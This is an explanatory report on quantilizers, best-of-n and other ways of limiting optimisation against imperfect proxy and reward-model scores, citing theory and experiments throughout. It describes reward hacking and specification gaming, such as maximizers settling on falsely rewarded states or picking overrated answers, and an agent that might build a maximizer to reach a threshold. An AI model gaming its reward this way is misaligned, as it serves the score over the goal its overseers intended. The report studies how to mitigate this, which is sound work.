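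For grants, the best evidence suggests that the highest-scoring proposals are not worse than merely good ones, since the NIH projects with the very best scores did better than the rest. But percentile scores can single out only about the best one in 100 proposals, while a language model's developer can select the best one in 100,000 candidates. A score that works well for NIH could therefore still fail under the developer's stronger selection.

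## What does drawing from the top fraction guarantee?

Drawing at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. The expected amount of any hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was before, whichever options cause it. This limit is useful only if the average harm was low before selection, and it doesn't guarantee that the selected options are better than ordinary ones.

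### How a quantilizer works

Taylor's quantilizer takes a base distribution, a proxy and a fraction q. In MIRI's example, the base distribution weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

1. Rank the options by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the options' base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last option would push the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
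3. Draw one of the counted options, with odds in proportion to the probability counted.

At q = 1, the rule samples from the whole base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, the rule gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring option the base distribution can produce.

To derive the bound, let p(a) be the base probability of option a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An option in the pool has its counted probability divided by q, and every other option has probability zero, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all options gives

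Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

Drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of drawing from the whole base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

According to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, the quantilizer is more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is easy to approximate with a language model, though, because the model's ordinary outputs are already samples from a base distribution. A developer can generate 100 answers, score them and pick one of the top ten at random. An answer with base probability p(a) appears 100 × p(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the answer's overall chance is still capped at 10 × p(a). Reaching rarer strategies this way takes much more computation, because finding the top one in a million takes about a million samples per decision.

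### A rare disaster in a trading program

MIRI describes an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million ordinary trading plans would cause a crash that costs $1 billion, so the average hidden cost is $1,000 per plan. Suppose also that visible profits follow a bell curve with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. The guaranteed value in the table is the average profit minus the highest expected cost that the cap allows.

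| q | Average profit | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.5 | $66,000 | $2,000 | $64,000 |
| 0.1 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| 0.01 | $103,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.001 | $117,000 | $1,000,000 | −$883,000 |

If a plan that causes a crash has the highest visible profit, a maximizer always picks it. If the plan is instead drawn at random from the top tenth (q = 0.1), the chance of a crash is at most one in 100,000.

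The guarantee is strongest near q = 0.1. As q shrinks below that, the possible cost grows in proportion to 1/q, while the average profit rises only slowly. The best q depends on the average cost, which the designer has to estimate. If the average cost were $100 instead of $1,000, the best q would be about 0.015.

These figures describe the worst case, in which all the dangerous plans are among the most profitable. If dangerous plans were equally common at every level of profit, the expected cost would stay at $1,000 for every q, and stronger selection would be better.

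### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. Let t be the largest factor by which a selection rule multiplies any option's probability under that distribution. All the hidden cost might fall on the option whose probability grows by this factor, which would make the expected cost as high as t × k. For a given k, the worst case therefore depends only on t.

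Among rules that raise no option's probability more than t-fold, the one with the highest average score multiplies the probabilities of the top-scoring options by t and drops the rest. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. For any rule the designer starts with, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. Taylor proved this result, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof and extends it to other kinds of hidden error.

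This guarantee requires randomness. Carey points out that many systems maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behavior, and that some always return a single action. An action with a base probability of one in a million then becomes a million times as likely, however heavily the designer weights similarity. Proposition 2.1, under which a fixed choice is always good enough, doesn't apply because it assumes the selector knows the relevant probabilities. The argument for randomizing is closer to the one behind MERIT's worst-case guarantee.

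A cautious designer might also skip the very top, for instance by drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. This has the same cap as drawing from the top 10% but a lower average score, so its guarantee is weaker when the harmful options could be anywhere in the ranking. Skipping the top makes sense only if the designer has reason to think the errors are concentrated there.

### Thresholds and even draws may have no useful cap

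A rule that accepts any plan with a profit above $80,000 doesn't cap the chance of a crash, because a program could follow it and still return a plan that causes a crash every time. MIRI discusses a related objection to satisficing, that an agent that only has to reach a threshold might build a maximizer to get there. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if building a maximizer is very rare in its base distribution.

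A threshold does have a cap if the program draws from the base distribution until an option passes, because the rule is then a quantilizer with q equal to the share of the base distribution that passes. The cap is 10 if one option in ten passes and a million if one in a million does, so a designer who hasn't measured that share doesn't know the cap.

An even draw over distinct options ignores how common each one is. Suppose ten different plans pass the threshold and one of them has a base probability of one in a million. An even draw picks that plan 10% of the time, which is 100,000 times its base probability. Disguised copies of a plan also raise its chance of being picked in an even draw, as they do in a grant lottery. Under a quantilizer, however, a thousand trivial variants of one harmful plan share the plan's original probability. In the language-model version, the developer should therefore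 keep duplicate answers in the draw.

### An early test with one false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that uses an even draw of this kind. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1, some of which are false. It explores until it has visited every state of its environment, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. This agent is a quantilizer only if the base distribution gives every state equal probability.

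Their theorem assumes that at most a fraction ε of the states have false rewards and that good states are plentiful, with at most a fraction δ of states worth less than δ. The pool then contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states, so at most ε/(1 − δ) of the pool is false. Even if the false states are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − ε/(1 − δ)]

The guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If one state in 1,000 has a false reward (ε = 0.001), the agent gets at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents that maximize reward can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

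They also ran a small test on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run reward of each action and mostly takes the best one, and with a version of Q-learning that chooses actions with softmax odds. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

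| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but it stayed on the false tile if it drew it, and its results varied far more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45 compared with 0.005 or less for Q-learning.

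With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the false one, so an exact version of the agent should have earned about 0.45 at each threshold. The actual figures are lower and differ by more than chance can explain, so something else about the agent, perhaps incomplete exploration, must have affected them. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the expected 0.60 and 0.72.

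Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if false rewards were scattered at random. It helps because the false rewards are in the states a maximizer prefers.

They also give an example in which counting distinct states works better than counting actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a false state that appears slightly better than the true one, and one action leads to the true state. A softmax rule over actions almost always reaches the false state, while an even draw over the two states picks the true one half the time. A quantilizer with random actions as its base distribution would also fail, because that distribution leads to the false state 99% of the time before any selection.

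### The cap, KL divergence and best-of-n

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio that the cap limits:

KL(Q‖p) = Σ Q(a) ln[Q(a)/p(a)]

For a quantilizer, the ratio is 1/q for every option in the pool, so the divergence is ln(1/q), or slightly less if the pool includes only part of an option's probability. Any rule that caps the ratio at 1/q has a divergence of at most ln(1/q), because the divergence is an average of the log of the ratio and can't exceed its largest value.

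A small divergence from the base distribution does not guarantee a low expected cost, as the example of training on heavy-tailed scores showed. Suppose the trading program picks a crash-causing plan 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base distribution. The divergence is only 0.08, but the expected cost rises from $1,000 to $10 million. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.92, which limits the expected cost to about $1,090.

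Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a bound that does follow from KL divergence. If the score's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M × √(KL/2). In the trading example, M is $1 billion, so the bound is about $200 million. The bound is correct but far too loose to protect against a rare disaster, so a designer worried about one should limit the ratio itself.

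Best-of-n also makes an option at most n times as likely, because an option with base probability p(a) appears among n samples with probability at most n × p(a). The next table compares best-of-10 with two quantilizers when scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rule | Average score | Cap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 | 2.30 |
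| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.28 | 4.1 | 1.40 |

The quantilizer gets a higher average score than best-of-10 when both have the same cap. If they are matched on KL divergence instead, best-of-10 scores higher, but its cap is more than twice as high. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice for guarding against a rare disaster when we don't know which options would cause it, though approximating it well takes more than ten samples. Best-of-n already provides the same kind of protection when n is small, but loses it as n grows.

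### What the base distribution has to provide

If one in 1,000 of a model's ordinary outputs is harmful, drawing from the top 10% could raise that to one in 100. Drawing from the top 10% is therefore acceptable only if ten times the ordinary harm is acceptable. In the three-output example, the bad output made up 2% of the base distribution, so a cap of 50 let it fill the whole pool.

The designer also needs evidence about the average harm. Ordinary outputs provide this for common harms but not for rare ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one trading plan in a million would cause a crash, someone would have to check about three million random plans and find none that would. The designer must also check the distribution the system actually samples from. If people would cause a crash once in a billion plans but a model trained to imitate them does so once in a million, the cap multiplies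 the model's higher rate.

Large hidden benefits can also cause trouble. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose every ordinary action has an unforeseen effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. The effects average zero, so ordinary behavior seems harmless. But the harms alone average 500, and a cap of 10 allows that to rise to 5,000. This limit gives no protection, because no single action can do more than 1,000 in harm. In the worst case, every action in the pool has the harmful effect, and none of the benefits that used to offset the harm remain.

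Taylor also found problems with repeated decisions, because the cap applies to each draw separately.

### When copying or maximizing is better

Carey writes true value as the visible score plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations. The best guarantee then depends on how high and how low the hidden part can go.

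A quantilizer has the best guarantee if selection can lower true value without limit but raise it only by a limited amount. The best q may still be 1, which means copying the demonstrations. In the trading example, suppose profits were spread evenly between $49,500 and $50,500. Selection could then add at most $500 to the average profit, and every q below 1 would have a worse guarantee than no selection.

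If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximizing or copying has a better guarantee than drawing from any top fraction in between. Suppose the highest score is 100, the top 10% average 80, the base distribution averages 50, and k is 1.

| Largest possible hidden loss | Maximizing | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 70 | 49 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 49 |

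The quantilizer loses its usual protection because one of the options it drops might have a large hidden benefit. In the base distribution, that benefit could offset a loss on every other option. Once the quantilizer drops that option, the full loss is possible at any q below 1, so the designer might as well pick the option with the highest score.

If hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other rule makes some options more likely and others less likely, and the first group could carry a hidden harm while the second carries an equally large benefit. General-purpose systems whose actions have far-reaching effects may be closest to this case, so the quantilizer's guarantee is easier to defend for narrow tasks where unexpected benefits are small.

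Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple video games. In one, a car had to cross a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the proxy was the ordinary score, while the true value also penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human games, using 380 to 3,835 recordings per task.

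In all three games, systems trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but had low true value, and the quantilizers achieved more true value. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than copying at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two games. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizers were the only baseline it beat in all three.

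The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball, because the hidden part could only lower the score there. The method did slightly worse than copying in that game, which is consistent with the theory because the guarantee limits losses but doesn't ensure an improvement. The networks also only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow, so the limit may not have held exactly.

### An error on a common output

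The cap gives little protection when the score's main error concerns something the system already does often. Wahi constructs an example with five outputs and two faulty proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
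| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution.

Wahi tests a method called bounded conditioning, which stands in for changes to a model's prompt. It multiplies each output's base probability by exp(t × f), where f is a fixed feature of the output and t can range from −2 to 2, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is not a quantilizer, because the limit on t does not set a cap of 1/q. With the full range of t allowed, the method makes output e about 22 times as likely under proxy A, and output a about 1.8 times as likely under proxy B. Its poor result with proxy B therefore doesn't test quantilizing, but Wahi reports enough figures to work out what a quantilizer would do.

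| Rule | True value with proxy A | True value with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Bounded conditioning, full budget | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, moderate quantilizing more than doubles true value because the overrated outputs are too rare to fill the pool. With proxy B, output *a* fills the whole pool when q is 0.5 or less, and any q below about 0.98 yields less true value than no selection.

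The bound still holds with proxy B. The score overrates output a by 0.9, so the average hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.45. At q = 0.5 the bound allows this to double to 0.9, and it does. But the bound is useful only if that average was tolerable to begin with, and here it was not. Changing q cannot fix that, so the designer has to correct the score or stop selecting on it.

An error this common is easy to find. Half of the ordinary outputs are a, so careful judges who checked ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one worthless answer with a score of 0.9. A designer can therefore check ordinary outputs to find common errors and use a quantilizer to limit the rare ones that such a check would miss.

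## Does less aggressive selection help with learned reward models?

Less aggressive selection helps when a developer has been selecting too hard, but most of the benefit seems to come from the weaker selection and little from the randomness. Generating fewer answers and keeping the best one can work as well as a weighted random draw, and correcting the reward model's score sometimes works better than either.

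### True value rises, then falls

Research on this question largely starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the stand-in for true value. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

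Under both methods, true value rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in true value well:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly true value rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks in true value, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

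The best-of-n formula implies a broad peak. Suppose true value peaks at n = 100.

| n | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 6 | 76% |
| 26 | 96% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |

A developer who doesn't know where the peak is can therefore stop early and lose little of the gain, without randomizing among good-enough options. Best-of-26 gives up 4% of the gain and needs about a quarter of the computation.

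Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy would cause only regressional failure, which can't explain the fall by itself. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or another kind of failure is occurring.

In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true value as stopping training early. The penalty didn't raise the true value reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

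### How much selection the data can support

*Scaling Laws* did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the proxy's training data consist of M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers are relevant to a given prompt. If the selection rule's KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in true value cannot exceed

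σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This formula comes from two separate limits. First, a rule that stays close to the base distribution can't favor good answers very much, no matter how accurate its score is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the data can't be used to find an answer better than the best of those.

Once K exceeds the second term, stronger selection can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the useful number of candidates would grow in proportion to M. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove is achievable supports growth only in proportion to the square root of M. With 100 times as much data, a developer could justify between 10 and 100 times as many candidates.

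More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest true value that each proxy reached at any n. The formula predicts that these peaks depend on the square root of the logarithm of M. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the training labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, the plain logarithm fit about equally well, so it is less certain that the peaks follow the exact formula than that they grow slowly with M.

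They also replaced best-of-n with exponential weighting, which multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that rises with its score. Soft best-of-n approximates exponential weighting when n is large. The peaks followed the same kind of curve, and the fits were nearly identical. This suggests that the data limit a weighted draw much as they limit choosing the top-scoring answer, although equally good fits don't prove that the two peaks were equally high.

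### When a softer choice should help

Khalaf and colleagues use proxy rank to describe when a downturn occurs. Rank runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer the model would write to 1 for the highest. If true value rises with rank over most of the range but falls near the top, increasing n in best-of-n eventually makes results worse. If true value is still rising at the top, a large enough n is safe, even if smaller values do harm.

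Their theorem that average true value changes direction at most once as n grows needs a condition they leave out, that true value has only one peak or one dip as rank increases. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their rank is between 0.6 and 0.9 or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. A single answer is worth 0.30 on average, best-of-4 0.53, best-of-100 only 0.01, and best-of-100,000 nearly 1, so the average changes direction twice. A developer who tests only a few values of n could therefore misjudge what happens at the others.

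Khalaf and colleagues offer three ways to adjust the strength of selection. The simplest is to change n. Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed and raises the temperature, which makes the draw more even. Best-of-Poisson, which they introduce, draws the number of candidates at random and then returns the top-scoring one:

1. Draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add one.
2. Generate that many answers.
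3. Return the answer with the highest proxy score.

Best-of-Poisson is appealing because a single parameter, μ, lets it closely match exponential weighting, the rule with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence. When the two have the same average score, measured by rank, their KL divergences differ by less than 0.01. But best-of-Poisson is also very close to ordinary best-of-n, so randomizing the number of candidates changes little. With an average of ten candidates, it picks an answer with an average rank of 0.901 and has a KL divergence of 1.32, compared with 0.909 and 1.40 for best-of-10.

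### Finding the right strength

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, sets n, μ or the temperature. It needs a set of answers that each have a proxy score and a true value. In practice, the true values would come from a more expensive reward model or a stronger language model acting as judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates how average true value would change if selection became slightly stronger, and looks for the setting where that change is zero. For soft best-of-n, this is the setting where rank and true value are no longer correlated among the answers the rule tends to pick.

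The developer has to collect these labels only once, but the judge must not share the proxy's errors, and a random sample is a poor basis for predicting the effects of strong selection. Half of the answers that best-of-100 returns come from the top 0.7% of the base distribution by proxy score, and 1,000 randomly chosen answers would include only about seven of those.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the idea on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made true value equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring answers, where true value fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% and n was at least about 50, soft best-of-n with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n.

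That comparison holds n fixed, but a developer could instead generate fewer answers. To distinguish the effects of the two remedies, suppose true value equals rank up to 0.95 and then falls linearly to 0 at the top rank.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.48 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-6, the best choice of n | 0.72 |
| Soft draw from a very large set, best temperature | 0.70 |
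| Even draw from the top 22%, the best fraction | 0.78 |
| Always the tenth-ranked of 100 | 0.90 |

The soft draw is far better than best-of-100. It is slightly worse than best-of-6 because it picks both low-ranked and overrated answers more often. The even draw beats best-of-6 by excluding everything below its cutoff. Always taking the tenth-ranked answer does much better than the even draw, so the even draw's advantage doesn't come from its randomness. Using the tenth-ranked rule requires knowing roughly where the downturn starts, but so does tuning any of the other methods. A different pattern of errors could change the order.

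In their more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the judgments of an established reward model and selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-n reached the peak true value and avoided the later decline. Best-of-n also reached a peak with a well-chosen n, so the main advantage of the temperature is that it lets a developer weaken the selection after generating many answers. Some proxies were always at odds with true value, and for those the best choice was not to select at all.

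### Seventy-five candidate robot actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the chosen movements for five control steps and then repeated the process. Because the score came from a simulator rather than a learned reward model, Khattar and colleagues could control its errors exactly.

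They introduced three kinds of error. One added noise of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects, another made the simulated arm respond too weakly, and the third made it respond too strongly. Each result below covers 600 attempts at 60 tasks, and "safe" means the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75: safe | Best-of-75: violations | Soft: safe | Soft: violations |
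|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Without any selection, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of attempts and broke a rule in 10.3%. Best-of-75 was therefore still slightly better overall than no selection, and soft selection added a modest gain. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best on both measures under every kind of error. Adjusted for the spread of the scores, the setting in the table is eight times as sharp for the weak arm as for noisy positions.

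The evidence for even this modest gain is weak. If the attempts are independent, each difference in safe completion has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so a gain of 4 points could be chance. The soft results in the table are also among the best of four settings that Khattar and colleagues compared on the same tasks.

With an error-free simulator, best-of-75 finished safely 49.8% of the time, less often than soft selection did with two of the faulty simulators. This suggests that soft selection, if it helped, did more than correct for the faulty simulators' errors. Even the error-free simulator predicts only five steps ahead, so its score is a proxy for finishing the task. Soft selection might help with that shortcoming too, or the difference might be luck.

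In one group of five tasks near people, when the simulated arm was too strong, best-of-30 finished safely in 82% of attempts, best-of-75 in 70%, and soft selection among 75 in 68%. Reducing the number of candidates did better than adding randomness, but this group had only 50 attempts per rule, and Khattar and colleagues picked it because its decline was unusually clear.

Changing how the score combined safety and progress worked even better in that group, raising safe completion to 86%, but it did not work in general. Across a larger set of tasks, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the simulated arm was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety no weight, and violations rose slightly.

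### Good enough on some scores, best on another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies satisficing differently. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It does not draw at random among the acceptable answers.

As the model writes, SITAlign takes ten candidates for each next token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the final scores that each would lead to. It then favors tokens with a high weighted sum of these estimates. A secondary score, such as harmlessness, gets weight only if the answer would otherwise miss that score's threshold, so SITAlign doesn't keep pushing for harmlessness once the answer is harmless enough.

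On a set of safety-related prompts, the paper reports that SITAlign did 22.3% better on helpfulness than a method that maximizes a weighted mix of the scores. Helpfulness was measured by how often GPT-4 judged an answer at least as good as the baseline's. The weighted-mix method scored higher on harmlessness, as one would expect when only SITAlign stops at a threshold. These results support using thresholds to balance several aims. They don't test whether thresholds prevent overoptimization, which the paper leaves to future work, and the helpfulness score can still be overoptimized.

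The thresholds in SITAlign's formal objective also apply to averages. With a threshold of −12, nine answers that score −8 and one that scores −36 would pass together, because their average is −10.8. A developer worried about rare harm would need to check each answer.

Even checking every option fails if the score doesn't reflect the harm. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe, then takes the one with the most predicted progress. With noisy positions, the rule picked an actually unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. The count left out decisions where no candidate looked safe, so part of the rise may come from difficult moments that were counted only when there were more candidates. But a larger set also gives the rule more chances to find a dangerous action that looks safe and has high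 predicted progress.

Choosing uniformly at random among the actions that look safe should behave differently, because the chance of picking a dangerous one depends on how common dangerous actions are in that group, and that share doesn't grow with the number of candidates. The drawback is that this rule ignores how much progress each action makes. Khattar and colleagues did not test it.

A random draw also can't distinguish between options with the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

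### Correcting the score and keeping the top choice

Another approach keeps the top-score rule but lowers the scores that are least trustworthy. Researchers call this pessimism. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure trustworthiness by how unfamiliar an answer looks:

1. Run ordinary answers through the reward model and record its internal activity partway through.
2. Train a second network to predict that activity from the answers.
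3. For each new answer, measure the second network's prediction error. A large error means the answer is unlike the ordinary ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues call this method caution. They tested it on questions with known answers, so they could count correct answers instead of relying on a learned stand-in for true value. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level math), MATH-500 (harder math), and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

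| Test | Best-of-n at its best n | Best-of-512 | Caution, n = 512 | Familiarity alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the damage from using 512 candidates, but it beat best-of-n at its best n only on GSM8K, by 1.8 points. On the other two tests, generating fewer candidates without the correction would have worked better.

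The method in the last column ignores the reward model and returns the most familiar answer. It did best of the four on the two harder tests, which reflects how misleading the reward model was there more than the merits of caution. Familiarity may also have helped by favoring answers in the requested format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and caution moved it down to 996th place.

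How well the penalty works depends on what the second network predicts and how large it is. When the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. A larger second network made smaller prediction errors but led to slightly worse choices, probably because it also predicted well on unusual answers, so the penalty no longer flagged them.

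Yu and colleagues also describe an earlier form of pessimism by Huang and colleagues (2025), which does use randomness. It samples answers so that the results stay close to the base distribution. Adam Block worked on both methods. The earlier method's performance did not decline as n grew, but Yu and colleagues report that it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most combinations of language model and reward model. This is some of the clearest evidence that a random rule can make the choice of n less risky without beating a well-chosen n.

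### Training against every score that fits the evidence

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes only that true value has a correlation of r with the proxy over ordinary behavior. Many different scores for true value would fit that assumption, and under some of them the proxy is a terrible guide to the rare behavior that strong optimization produces. The paper's method trains a system to do as well as possible under the least favorable of these scores.

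If both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under ordinary behavior, the gain in true value is at least

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the system's average proxy score, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from ordinary behavior. It averages the squares of the probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so it penalizes large increases in an option's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does.

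The same formula applies to choosing among a language model's answers. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the correlation above which each rule is certain to beat no selection.

| Rule | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.21 |
| Even draw from the top half | 0.60 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.67 |
| Even draw from the top 15% | 0.76 |
| Even draw from the top 10% | 0.81 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.93 |

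These are worst-case figures, and a rule may well help at much lower correlations. They still make a strong case for light selection when the proxy is poor, and they favor best-of-n over an even draw. Best-of-10 and an even draw from the top 15% have about the same average score, but the draw needs a higher correlation to guarantee that it helps. The quantilizer's advantage depends on a different assumption, that the hidden cost is low on average and never negative, so the better rule depends on what the developer knows about the proxy's errors.

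Liu and colleagues tried their method in five settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model. In the language-model test, the proxy was a model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stood in for true value. Their method did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalizes departures from ordinary behavior, and it was competitive on true value. An ensemble of several reward models improved true value only a little over the starting model.

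The worst-case comparison favors their method because it measures what the method was trained to maximize. The developer also has to choose r without seeing true value. Liu and colleagues picked the r with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language model. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Testing an even draw directly

The main experiments here compare best-of-n with softmax sampling or with corrected scores, so they provide little evidence about drawing uniformly from the top fraction. Softmax sampling is an imperfect substitute because it has no cutoff. The robot study's softest setting lost most of the gain, but for this reason that result isn't evidence against drawing uniformly from the top tenth.

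Researchers could test this directly without generating new answers. Aouad and colleagues already have proxy scores and stand-in true values for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues used a public dataset with 12,600 answers per prompt. For each prompt, researchers could average the true values of the top half, the top tenth and the top hundredth by proxy score, and compare these averages with best-of-n at its best n. Including the average true value at a fixed rank, such as the 95th percentile, would show whether any advantage came from choosing at random or only from avoiding the top-scoring answers.

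## Do the safeguards hold over many decisions and further training?

The safeguards weaken over many decisions unless the designer applies them to the whole course of action rather than to each step. They also don't control what a model learns in training. If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the top-scoring fraction of its own outputs, the cumulative selection can be severe even when each round is mild.

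### Ten mild draws can equal one extreme one

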